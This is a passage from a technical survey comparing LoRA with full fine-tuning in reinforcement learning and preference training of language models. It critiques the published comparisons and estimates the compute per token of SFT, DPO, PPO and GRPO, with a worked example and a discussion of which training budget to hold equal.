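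The 0.8-point gap is also small. With 805 test instructions, the choice of instructions alone gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points, more than twice the gap. The details of the KL penalty affected the win rate as much as the adapter did. AlpacaFarm's code sets negative values of the penalty to zero, and when Sun and colleagues removed that step, LoRA's win rate fell to 46.7%, level with full fine-tuning. Replacing KL with Jensen–Shannon divergence raised it to 49.8%.

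Sun and colleagues found a larger difference in factual accuracy. They asked the models for short biographies and checked each claim. The SFT model was right on 39.7% of its claims, PPO with LoRA on 39.4% and the fully fine-tuned PPO model on 34.5%. The LoRA result is more impressive because that model trained for more steps and so had more time to lose accuracy. Response length may explain part of the gap, since the fully fine-tuned model wrote 248 tokens per biography and the LoRA model 171, and a longer answer has more room for errors. But a LoRA model trained without a KL penalty wrote 218 tokens and was still right on 38.4% of its claims, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

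Others tend to omit these qualifications when they cite the work. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites it as evidence that LoRA "can match or even slightly outperform full fine-tuning" in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results are consistent with that claim, but Sun and colleagues never ran full fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

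When a program can check an answer, as it often can in mathematics, training needs no reward model, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. Thinking Machines ran its reinforcement learning experiments in this setting, with an algorithm close to GRPO. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and swept the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Even rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the results. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on a harder problem set, the learning curves were almost identical for every LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning, and the models did similarly well on competition problems outside the training set.

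Thinking Machines had expected this result, based on its count of the bits of information that training supplies. An update in these methods is the advantage multiplied by a direction, the gradient of the response's log-probability. That direction depends on the model and the sampled response, and would be the same whatever the checker counted as correct. All the update's information about the task must therefore come from the advantage, which is one number per response. If that number can take M distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ M bits, or one bit when M is 2.

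By this count, even very long training runs supply little information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, learned from about 5.3 million responses, which supplied roughly 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results. The argument limits how much an adapter needs to store but doesn't guarantee that training will find good values for its weights. In one of Thinking Machines' own SFT experiments, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning at large batch sizes regardless of rank, probably because a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix.

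*TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K with a much smaller adapter, in which GRPO trained only 13 parameters. Part of this result may reflect the choice of model. Thinking Machines used Llama for its GSM8K runs because Qwen's pretraining included data that improved its maths, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Training 13 parameters may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has but not to teach it a new one.

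Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about very small adapters. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on about 17,400 maths problems, using a variant of GRPO, and tested more than a dozen ways of choosing the trainable weights. One of these was DoRA, which modifies LoRA by learning the size and direction of the weights separately. The middle column below gives the averages they report, and the last column gives the plain mean of their six benchmark scores.

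| Trained weights | Printed average (%) | Mean of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| All | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |

The printed averages are higher than the plain means of the benchmark scores, by about six points for the trained models and about four for the starting model, so they make training look more useful than it does by the plain means. By those means, LoRA at rank 32 did no better than the starting model, and LoRA at rank 1 did worse.

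In Yin and colleagues' experiments, LoRA scored higher at rank 16 than at rank 32, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason that rank 32 trailed full fine-tuning, although they conclude that reinforcement learning needs some minimum number of trainable weights. The learning rate is a more likely reason. They gave every method the same rate, 10⁻⁵, and describe these shared settings as a way to ensure a fair comparison. If LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, at least one of the two was far from its best setting. The only other rates they tried for LoRA were lower. Halving the rate left the printed average almost the same, at 42.3%, as one would expect if the adapter had barely changed the model at either rate.

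Yin and colleagues' advice to "stop using LoRA for RLVR training" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) rests mainly on DoRA's 4.1-point lead over LoRA. That lead shrank to 0.2 points on a 7-billion-parameter model, and they did not run full fine-tuning at that size. In the SFT experiments on maths data in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), LoRA and several of its variants improved at nearly the same pace once each had a well-tuned learning rate, and most differences lay within the variation between runs. DoRA could still have a real advantage in reinforcement learning, but a comparison at one shared learning rate can't establish it.

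Other setups have produced failures that a count of bits wouldn't predict. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), GRPO training collapsed abruptly when the rank was high enough, and constant learning rates also led to collapse at a batch size of 64. Larger batches alone did not prevent the collapse at high rank. Thinking Machines had used constant rates and seen no such collapse at high rank. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the disagreement to the combination of batch size, length of training and learning rate schedule, and does not name a rank at which LoRA generally fails. A higher rank can also mean larger steps, as it does when α rises with r, so a collapse at high rank may have nothing to do with capacity.

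The best adapter design can also depend on the training method. In SFT, giving more rank to the layers with the largest gradients improves results. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) applied the same recipe to a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained with GRPO on GSM8K. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with equal rank in every layer, although both adapters had the same number of trainable weights. Under GRPO the layers were much more similar in importance, and shrinking the adapter in some of them removed updates the model needed. A comparison of SFT with GRPO that used this adapter for both would therefore favour SFT, even though both methods would train the same number of weights.

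Two further studies are less informative about low rank. *SRPO* reports a small shortfall for LoRA, equivalent to less than one problem on a 30-problem maths test. But the adapter had rank 128 and the training included feedback on every token, so the argument about one bit per response does not apply. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* lacked the memory to run full fine-tuning, so its results can show which of ranks 8, 64 and 256 works best but not how far each falls short of full fine-tuning.

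### Whether the order of preference methods changes

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compares SFT with DPO in more than 300 experiments. It covers LLaMA and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, instruction-tuned versions of both, two preference datasets, and five benchmarks of helpfulness and harmlessness. SFT beat DPO in some of these settings, but the experiments trained adapters, using either LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. They don't show whether SFT would still beat DPO if both methods trained every weight.

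*From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) tested whether the ranking of preference methods depends on the adapter, though only for LoRA and QLoRA. Arcan trained models to sort text from 189 clinical-style interviews into four classes by signs of anxiety and depression. The methods were DPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad instead of pairs. Each method ran with both adapters, first on the original data and then with the classes rebalanced. The scores below are the best of four runs, measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight.

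| Data and adapter | DPO | ORPO | KTO | ORPO − DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, LoRA | 24.7 | 31.8 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Original, QLoRA | 21.7 | 31.7 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Rebalanced, LoRA | 24.9 | 38.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| Rebalanced, QLoRA | 34.9 | 36.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

The three methods always ranked in the same order, but the size of ORPO's lead varied. On the rebalanced data, ORPO beat DPO by 13 points with LoRA and by about one point with QLoRA. A reader would reject DPO based on the LoRA results but might consider the two methods tied based on the QLoRA results.

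Arcan attributes DPO's improvement to its sensitivity to class balance. But rebalancing raised DPO's best score by 13 points with QLoRA and by only 0.2 with LoRA, so class balance can't be the whole cause. DPO's average over the four rebalanced runs was also much higher with QLoRA, at 29.5 against 21.3, so one lucky run doesn't explain the difference. QLoRA's lower precision should add error, not remove it. Perhaps the shared training settings suited DPO better in that configuration. Tuning each configuration separately would have shown whether they did.

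KTO's score is little evidence of how well the method works, because the KTO runs failed whichever adapter they used. Average recall was exactly 25% and precision was 7.9%, which is the result when a model gives all the text the same label and so finds every example of one class and none of the other three. Ranking KTO last on this score would wrongly treat the failed runs as evidence that the method is weak.

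Label noise could also change an adapter's effect from one dataset to another. Ma trained image classifiers on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. On three of four vision models, a rank-1 adapter had a lower test loss than full training of the same matrices, probably because it could not fit the wrong labels. A language model with 7 billion weights did worse with LoRA than with full training at every rank tested. People often disagree about preference pairs too, so a small adapter might help, but we can't infer from image classifiers how much it would help DPO or a reward model.

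### What the results support for each kind of training

For reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the most carefully tuned comparison found that rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning on maths problems. Yin and colleagues found otherwise, but they used a shared learning rate that probably put LoRA at a disadvantage. Repeating their experiment with separate rates would test this. The collapses in *Structure Over Scale* are harder to dismiss. They suggest that the match depends on the training schedule and batch size, and that a high rank is not automatically safer.

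The evidence for preference training is much weaker. Feng and Yang used what they call DPO with both full fine-tuning and an adapter, but on a task where its loss is almost the same as the SFT loss. Sun and colleagues took their full fine-tuning result from another source. Arcan and *A Deep Dive* compared methods only with adapters. None of these studies found that switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning reverses the ranking of two preference methods, but their designs could not have ruled it out.

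These studies give an idea of how large the distortions can be. Better learning rates raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points in Alderete and colleagues' test. A poor choice of α lowered the win rate of Sun and colleagues' PPO runs by about six points, and switching from LoRA to QLoRA changed ORPO's lead over DPO by nearly twelve points in Arcan's rebalanced runs. If one method trains an adapter and the other trains every weight, a lead of two or three points could come entirely from that difference. If both use LoRA at a learning rate tuned for only one of them, the lead could come from the tuning.

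## Counting the compute each method uses

Two methods can train the same weights on the same prompts and still use very different amounts of compute, because some methods run each response through several models. A rough estimate of the compute requires only the size of each model, the number of tokens, and the forward and backward passes run on each token.

### Operations per token

To process one token, a matrix with N weights does about N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. The backward pass then computes two gradients, one for the matrix's input, which is passed back to earlier layers, and one for its weights, which the optimizer uses to update them. Each gradient takes another 2N operations, so the backward pass takes 4N and the two passes together take 6N. Matrices hold nearly all of a language model's weights, so the same estimate works for a whole model, with N as its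 total number of weights.

SFT runs one forward and one backward pass on each token, which takes 6N FLOPs, where N is the number of model parameters. SimPO and ORPO also take 6N FLOPs per token, because neither uses a reference model. DPO adds a forward pass through the frozen reference model, which raises the total to 8N.

PPO has the most steps to count. The policy generates a response, then processes it again to compute the old probabilities needed for clipping. The reference, reward and value models each process it once. These five forward passes take 10N. Updating the policy and the value model takes 6N each, for a total of 22N. GRPO has no value model, and many current versions also drop the reference model.

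| Operations per token | SFT, SimPO, ORPO | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the response | – | – | 2N | 2N |
| Old probabilities | – | – | 2N | 2N |
| Reference model | – | 2N | 2N | – |
| Reward model | – | – | 2N | 2N |
| Value model | – | – | 2N | – |
| Updating the policy | 6N | 6N | 6N | 6N |
| Updating the value model | – | – | 6N | – |
| **Total** | **6N** | **8N** | **22N** | **12N** |

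The table assumes that all the models are the same size and that each rollout goes through one update pass. Token counts include both prompts and responses, since the models process both. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, N is the number of weights each token uses.

The table also leaves out the attention step, in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. For a model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4096, attention adds about 1% to the compute of a forward pass over a 500-token sequence. At 16,000 tokens it adds about 30%, so the table's count is too low for models that write long chains of reasoning.

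DPO can use less than 8N compute per token. Its dataset and reference model never change, so the reference model gives the same scores on every pass over the data. Code that stores these scores does the 2N computation only once, which lowers the average over three epochs to about 6.7N per token. PPO can't reuse scores this way because it generates new responses each round.

### How current software differs from the table

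NVIDIA's guide to a current training library, *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, lists almost the same steps: generation, scoring, value predictions, log-probabilities, value update and policy update. But its sample configuration trains four times on each batch of rollouts. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of the widely used TRL library, also makes four passes by default, while an example configuration for the library verl makes one. With all the models in the table, four passes take 10N + 4 × 12N = 58N per token, so "PPO with default settings" can mean 22N or 58N, depending on the library.

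The number of mini-batches is a separate setting. Xu and colleagues split 512 rollouts into four mini-batches, so each pass makes four weight updates. Splitting the batch adds almost no arithmetic because each rollout is still processed once per pass.

Other options change the total by smaller amounts:

- **Gradient checkpointing**, on by default in Hugging Face's PPO code, saves memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. An update then costs up to 8N. If every method uses it, SFT costs 8N, DPO 10N, GRPO 14N and PPO 26N.
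- **Reusing the sampler's probabilities** removes the pass for old probabilities. verl's *Rollout Correction* offers this as an option. Its example configuration leaves the option off, and there is a reason to recompute: the sampling and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights.
- **Warming up the value model** means training it alone for the first few steps. The policy still generates responses during this time, so in the table's terms each token costs 16N without improving the policy at all.

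GRPO's compute also depends on its settings. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets β to zero by default, which removes the reference model, and makes one update per batch of rollouts. With a single update, the old probabilities are the current ones, so the update's forward pass can supply them. If a program checks the answers, GRPO needs no reward model either, and its compute falls to 8N per token, the same as DPO. The original formula includes a KL penalty, as does the pseudocode in the documentation of another library, SWIFT. With that penalty and a learned reward model, GRPO uses 14N per token. If a paper reports only "GRPO", its compute per token is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost two.

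### What LoRA saves

LoRA freezes the original weights, so training no longer needs their gradients. That removes 2N of the 6N FLOPs per token in an update. The other 4N remains because each token still passes forward through the whole model, and the gradient still passes back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in earlier layers.

The adapters add some work of their own. For a square matrix of width n and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines counts 3n² multiply–add pairs for full fine-tuning and 2n² + 6nr for LoRA. The ratio is

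2/3 + 2r/n

At n = 4096, an adapter needs 67% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256.

LoRA reduces the compute needed for updates but not for generation or scoring, which involve no weight gradients. It therefore saves a smaller share of the total for methods that use more of their compute on generation and scoring. The figures below ignore the small amount of compute the adapters themselves add.

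| Method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SimPO, ORPO | 6N | 4N | 33% |
| DPO | 8N | 6N | 25% |
| PPO, adapters on policy and value model | 22N | 18N | 18% |
| PPO, adapter on policy only | 22N | 20N | 9% |
| GRPO | 12N | 10N | 17% |

The adapter setting in Hugging Face's PPO code applies only to the policy, so a user who turns on LoRA there and trains every weight of the value model saves about 9% of the compute. In DPO, using the policy with its adapter switched off as the reference model saves memory, but the reference pass still takes 2N FLOPs per token.

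Switching every method in a comparison from full fine-tuning to LoRA changes how much compute the methods use relative to each other. PPO uses 3.7 times as much compute per token as SFT under full fine-tuning, and 4.5 times as much when every trained model uses an adapter.

### A worked example

This example uses a model with 7 billion weights and a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs, where each prompt and response together make 500 tokens. Each method goes through the data once.

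DPO processes both responses in every pair, which makes 120,000 sequences or 60 million tokens:

8 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

PPO with one rollout per prompt processes half as many tokens, 30 million, at 22N FLOPs each, or 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in all. It also needs a reward model. Training one of the same size on the 60,000 pairs takes 6N FLOPs for each of 60 million tokens, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸, which brings the total to 7.1 × 10¹⁸.

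GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt processes 240 million tokens at 12N FLOPs per token, for a total of 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Adding the same reward model raises the total to 2.3 × 10¹⁹.

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Full fine-tuning (10¹⁸ operations) | Relative to DPO | LoRA (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses | 30 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| SimPO or ORPO | 60 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
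| DPO | 60 | 3.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| PPO, one rollout | 30 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| GRPO, eight rollouts | 240 | 22.7 | 6.8 | 18.5 |

The token counts for PPO and GRPO leave out the reward model's training data, but the operation counts include it. The figures in the LoRA column apply only if the value and reward models also use adapters.

The methods rank differently by total compute than by compute per token. GRPO uses about half as much compute per token as PPO, but this GRPO run uses three times as much in total as the PPO run because it samples eight times as many responses. The gap in total compute between PPO and DPO is smaller than their per-token figures of 22N and 8N suggest, because DPO processes two responses per prompt and PPO here processes one.

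Realistic settings can widen that gap considerably. With four update passes per rollout, PPO's total rises to 1.5 × 10¹⁹, more than four times DPO's. NVIDIA's sample PPO configuration draws 16 rollouts per prompt, which would bring the total to about 7.6 × 10¹⁹ even with one update pass.

The number of epochs also matters. In their dialogue and safety experiments, Xu and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs and PPO for five. In our example, those schedules would require 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations for DPO and 2.6 × 10¹⁹ for PPO, nearly four times as many. PPO's lead therefore came with several times as much computation, though that doesn't make the comparison unfair, since more epochs might not have helped DPO. Whether a comparison should equalise operations or some other budget depends on its purpose.

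### Why GPU-hours differ from operation counts

Researchers pay for GPUs by the hour, but the amount of arithmetic a GPU does in an hour varies widely, mainly because it usually does much less when generating text than when training on it. During training, the GPU processes all the tokens in a sequence together, so with a 500-token sequence, each weight it reads from memory is used for 500 tokens. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so each weight it reads is used for only one token per response. A 7-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 14GB, and the GPU has to read all of it to add one token to each response in the batch. Unless the batch is large, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory.

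Hugging Face describes generation as often the main bottleneck in online training. In timings from verl's *Recipe* for a one-step-off-policy trainer, one training step took 699 seconds, including 207 for generation, 119 for recomputing the old probabilities and 344 for updating the policy. If each rollout went through one update, these three stages need about 2N, 2N and 6N operations per token, where N is the number of model parameters. At the speed of the recomputation, the update would have taken 357 seconds, close to the 344 measured, but generation would have taken 119 seconds instead of 207. Generation therefore took 1.7 times as long per operation as the recomputation, even with software built for fast sampling.

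Slower generation adds more GPU time to some methods than to others. If the GPUs in the worked example perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, DPO takes 2.3 GPU-hours, PPO 5.0 and GRPO 15.8. If generation ran at a tenth of that speed, DPO would still take 2.3 GPU-hours, but PPO would take 7.6 and GRPO 36.8. GRPO would go from about 7 times DPO's GPU-hours to about 16 times, with no change in the operation counts.

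Long responses can leave a GPU underused, because a batch finishes only when its longest response does. NVIDIA's sample configuration allows responses of up to 14,336 tokens. If one response runs to that length and the rest stop at 1,000 tokens, a GPU may spend most of the generation stage on that one response.

GPUs also sit idle between stages. NVIDIA's default setup puts the policy, the value model and the sampler on the same GPUs and moves them in and out of memory as each stage needs them. Other setups give generation its own GPUs. Hugging Face's example for models of 70 billion weights or more uses four machines for training and a fifth for generation, and if the two stages take turns, one group is always idle. In verl's test, generating the next batch while training on the current one cut the run from 18 hours 21 minutes to 13 hours 6 minutes. But the model then learned from slightly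 out-of-date responses, so the faster run did not use quite the same method.

LoRA's saving of a third may not show up in GPU-hours either. Feng and Yang saw no noticeable reduction in training time with LoRA on GPT-2, which they attribute to their H100 GPUs being limited by arithmetic rather than memory. But LoRA also removes arithmetic, so a run limited by arithmetic should have become faster. Overhead is a more likely explanation. Adapters add many small matrix multiplications, which GPUs handle inefficiently, and Feng and Yang also used different software for their LoRA runs.

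The same gap appears on larger models. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train three kinds of model on grid puzzles. They chose a configuration for each and recorded how much compute the selected runs used. In each cell below, the first number is for full fine-tuning and the second is for LoRA.

| Model | Minutes per epoch | Epochs | GPU-hours | Accuracy (%) |
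|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, 1.7 billion weights | 52.8 / 53.5 | 20 / 25 | 70.3 / 89.1 | 53.9 / 54.4 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.7 billion active | 371.7 / 318.6 | 5 / 5 | 62.0 / 53.1 | 32.6 / 32.9 |
| Encoder–decoder, about 2 billion | 14.1 / 27.2 | 30 / 10 | 28.2 / 18.1 | 21.1 / 10.8 |

LoRA cut GPU-hours for two of the models but raised them by 27% for the decoder, whose selected LoRA run lasted 25 epochs instead of 20. Each LoRA epoch used 67–80% as many operations as an epoch without LoRA, so the longer run needed no more operations in total. But each epoch took as long with LoRA as without it, so the five extra epochs increased GPU-hours.

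The other two savings have different causes. With the mixture-of-experts model, LoRA made each epoch 14% faster, less than half the speedup expected from the count. With the encoder–decoder, each epoch took almost twice as long, and the total fell only because the selected run stopped after 10 epochs instead of 30. That run also reached about half the accuracy, yet in GPU-hours alone it would look like LoRA's biggest success of the three.

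The mixture-of-experts runs used a newer GPU, the H200. In counting GPU-hours, Nishat and colleagues treat one hour on it as two hours on an H100, which they describe as an accounting convention. This affects comparisons between rows but not within a row.

### Costs that papers usually leave out

Generating preference data can take more compute than the training that uses it. For a second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, Feng and Yang sampled ten continuations for each of 131 poems and kept only those that were neither too close to the original nor too far from it. The 1,310 samples yielded 97 pairs. At that rate, building the worked example's 60,000 pairs would take about 810,000 samples and 5.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, 1.7 times as many as the DPO run. Feng and Yang's filter was unusually strict, and an experimenter who uses a ready-made dataset spends no compute building it. But someone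 had to build that dataset, often with human labour that operation counts don't include.

Training the reward model makes up 35% of PPO's total compute in the worked example and 11% of GRPO's. This compute isn't counted when researchers download a reward model instead of training one. Hugging Face did this in the benchmark for its PPO code, which started from an SFT model and a reward model that another project had already trained. That is sensible for testing code, but comparing PPO's compute with DPO's this way would leave out reward model training, which DPO doesn't need.

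PPO and DPO usually both start from an SFT model, so the compute used for SFT can be left out when comparing them. It must be counted when comparing either with ORPO, whose loss already includes an SFT term and which can start from the pretrained model. In the worked example, one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses raises DPO's total compute from 3.4 × 10¹⁸ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸, or from 1.3 to 1.8 times ORPO's.

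The SFT stage also matters when comparing SFT with DPO. Feng and Yang trained their best DPO model with nine epochs of SFT and then five of DPO, while their best SFT model had only the nine epochs of SFT. DPO's lead of 0.18 points came with five extra epochs of training. Continuing SFT for one more epoch didn't help, so extra training alone may not explain the lead, but Feng and Yang didn't run SFT for the full fourteen epochs.

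Papers rarely report failed runs. If a quarter of a method's runs collapse, each usable run effectively takes a third more compute than is counted for that run alone. This affects reinforcement learning most, since its runs use a lot of compute and, as *Structure Over Scale* found, can collapse abruptly.

Tuning usually takes the most compute. A search like that of Gorbatovski and colleagues tries at least 24 settings for each method. In the worked example, 24 DPO runs use 8.1 × 10¹⁹ operations and 24 PPO runs use 1.1 × 10²⁰. The ratio of PPO to DPO compute falls from 2.1 for a single run to 1.4 for 24, because all the PPO runs can share one reward model. The GPU-hours that Nishat and colleagues report cover only the selected runs, not the preceding search over 624 configurations.

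If researchers tune DPO over 24 settings and run PPO once with settings from an older paper, DPO has used 11 times as much compute as PPO, but a table of the final runs would show PPO using more compute.

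## Choosing which budget to hold equal

Two training runs can match on one budget and differ widely on the others. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples responses, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. Both methods trained LoRA adapters on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Each got 19,200 responses to the same 100 counting problems, and a program checked the answers.

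| Problems and method | Sampled responses | Training tokens (millions) | Weight updates | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, RFT | 19,200 | 47.2 | 6,920 | 65.9 |
| Easy, GRPO | 19,200 | 12.4 | 300 | 74.3 |
| Mixed, RFT | 19,200 | 15.9 | 1,992 | 69.6 |
| Mixed, GRPO | 19,200 | 23.0 | 300 | 78.8 |

RFT trained on nearly four times as many tokens as GRPO on the easy problems, while GRPO trained on about 45% more than RFT on the mixed ones. GRPO led by 8 to 9 points both times, so token count probably doesn't explain its lead, at least on this one synthetic task. If Chaudhry had matched the methods on weight updates, RFT would have stopped after 4% of its training on the easy problems.

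### What each budget favours

Whichever budget a comparison holds equal, it favours methods that make heavy use of something the budget doesn't count.

| Budget held equal | Question it answers | Methods it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Update steps | Which method gains most per weight update? | Those that process more text per update |
| Epochs | Which gains most per pass over the dataset? | Those that sample new responses on every pass |
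| Prompts | Which learns most from a limited set of tasks? | Those that sample many responses per prompt |
| Preference labels | Which learns most from a limited number of human judgements? | Those that train a reward model, which can score new responses without more labels |
| Tokens | Which learns most from a given amount of text? | Those that run several models on each token, such as PPO |
| Operations | Which makes the best use of arithmetic? | Those that generate a lot, since generation is slow per operation |
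| GPU-hours | Which gives the best result for the money? | Those with fast software, and offline methods |
| KL divergence | Which improves most for a given drift from the reference model? | Those that need a lot of compute, which this budget ignores |

### Steps, epochs and prompts

Giving both methods the same number of training steps works well when comparing two losses that process the same data in the same way. It is misleading when one method is online. For example, an update on 64 prompts covers 128 responses in DPO but 512 in GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt.

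A step count can also leave out a whole stage of training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT followed by GRPO with five methods that blend or alternate the two kinds of training. SFT followed by GRPO averaged 57.0% on six maths benchmarks, and the best of the five averaged 53.2%. Every method trained for 500 steps, but this count excluded the SFT stage before GRPO. Limozin and colleagues therefore also tested a version with 50 GRPO steps. It still beat all five methods on maths and used less compute, so the uncounted compute in the SFT stage can't explain the lead.

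An epoch means different things for different methods. DPO reuses the same responses on a second pass, while GRPO samples new responses to the same prompts and can therefore use many more passes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of GRPO training fixed and repeated smaller and smaller sets of maths problems to fill it. Repeating a set 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 repeats caused overfitting. With two epochs each, GRPO would probably be undertrained, and with 25 each, DPO would probably overfit.

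Comparing methods at an equal number of prompts makes sense when good prompts are scarce, as difficult problems with checkable answers often are, but it doesn't account for the number of responses sampled per prompt. Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with 4, 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt. For a given number of prompts, 32 responses always gave the best result, but those runs sampled eight times as many responses as the runs with 4. For a given amount of compute, fewer responses per prompt worked better at low budgets and more worked better at high ones. The same runs therefore support different advice about how many responses to sample, depending on whether prompts or compute are held equal.

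Some papers report several budgets side by side. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares online preference methods at 20,000 prompts per iteration. At that setting, its own method, DENPO, needed 320,000 preference judgements, while INPO, a rival method, needed 600,000. The paper also compares checkpoints that used similar GPU-hours. On one chat benchmark, DENPO scored 57.88 after 47.89 GPU-hours, and a rival run scored 45.56 after 45.90. That comparison rests on a single run, but the 4% difference in GPU time is too small to explain the gap in scores.

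### Preference labels

Human judgements can cost more than the GPUs. When they do, giving each method the same number of labels shows which performs best on a given labelling budget. PPO can then use its reward model to score any number of new responses. This stops being fair when each new score costs as much as a label, for example because a person or a laboratory test has to supply it. The budget should then include every score used during training.

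*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies this rule to a protein model, giving online and offline DPO the same budget of 100, 500 or 1,000 scored samples. It measures success by TM-score, which is 1 when two protein structures match perfectly. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Online DPO scored about the same as offline at 100 samples, was clearly ahead at 500 and reached 0.708 at 1,000. An experiment that stopped at 100 samples would therefore have shown no advantage for online training. These scores are means over five seeds for a single protein.

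### Tokens, operations and GPU-hours

Counting tokens gives equal weight to a token that PPO passes through four models and one that SFT passes through a single model. Counting operations fixes this if the count includes every pass. Tan and colleagues count 6N per token for GRPO, which covers the update but leaves out generation and the reference model. Their runs needed at least 10N. The omission hardly affects comparisons among their own runs, since all used GRPO. In a comparison with SFT, which does take 6N, it would understate GRPO's relative compute by at least 40%.

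Even a correct total doesn't show how a run divided its compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, which describes equal-compute GRPO experiments, Wilhelm (2026) points out that a larger model uses more operations per token and so gets fewer updates or rollouts. Comparing two model sizes at the same total therefore also means comparing two training schedules. Wilhelm recommends that papers report both the total and how it was divided among model size, rollouts, updates and feedback.

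GPU-hours come closest to what a team pays, and they can show differences that no other budget does. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang et al., 2024) compares two versions of online DPO, which samples two responses to each prompt, ranks them with a reward model and applies the DPO loss to the pair. The synchronous version alternates between generation and training, while the asynchronous version overlaps them, as in verl's test.

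Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot both synchronously and asynchronously, using eight H100 GPUs and 100,000 samples for each run. GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, but asynchronous training took 38% less time. On GSM8K maths problems, with a smaller model, asynchronous training took 129 minutes instead of 218, and accuracy was 52.6% instead of 52.2%. They call this "68% faster", which is the increase in speed. The time saved was 41%, close to the chatbot's 38%. If the two methods had been compared only at equal steps, samples or tokens, they would have looked the same.

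GPU-hours depend on the software as well as the training method. In the smaller summarization experiments, only the asynchronous version generated text with vLLM, a library built for fast sampling. The synchronous version used an ordinary training library, which was 12 times slower at generation in a test with a 7-billion-weight model. Some of the 25% speedup reported for the summarization experiments must therefore come from the library. The chatbot experiment is a fairer comparison because both versions used vLLM. The GSM8K results also include a PPO run that took 864 minutes to reach 50.3%. Another group ran it on comparable GPUs with its own code, so it is unclear how much of the fourfold difference in time is due to PPO.

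### KL divergence

Holding KL divergence from the reference model equal makes sense when drift is the main worry. Experimenters have to measure KL at many checkpoints and compare the methods' scores at equal KL. Setting the same β for two methods does not make their KL equal, since β acts differently in each loss.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, did this on four public preference datasets. In place of human preferences, they used an 11-billion-weight "golden" preference model to relabel the data and later judge the results. Offline training applied IPO, a close relative of DPO, directly to the relabelled pairs. Online training used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then ranked fresh responses for the same IPO loss. The trained models had 770 million weights. They pooled offline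 results from several learning rates, values of β and run lengths, but trained online with a single setting that earlier work had tuned on one of the datasets.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. At a given KL, online training generally had the higher win rate. Its peak was also higher on all four datasets, though the gap was smaller on two of them. Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the difference.

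| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle the pairs and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on the Chat Arena data |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the finished online model | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline models are worse at telling good responses from bad | Use the trained models to classify the preference pairs | Offline models classified better (60–70% correct, against under 50%) but wrote worse responses |
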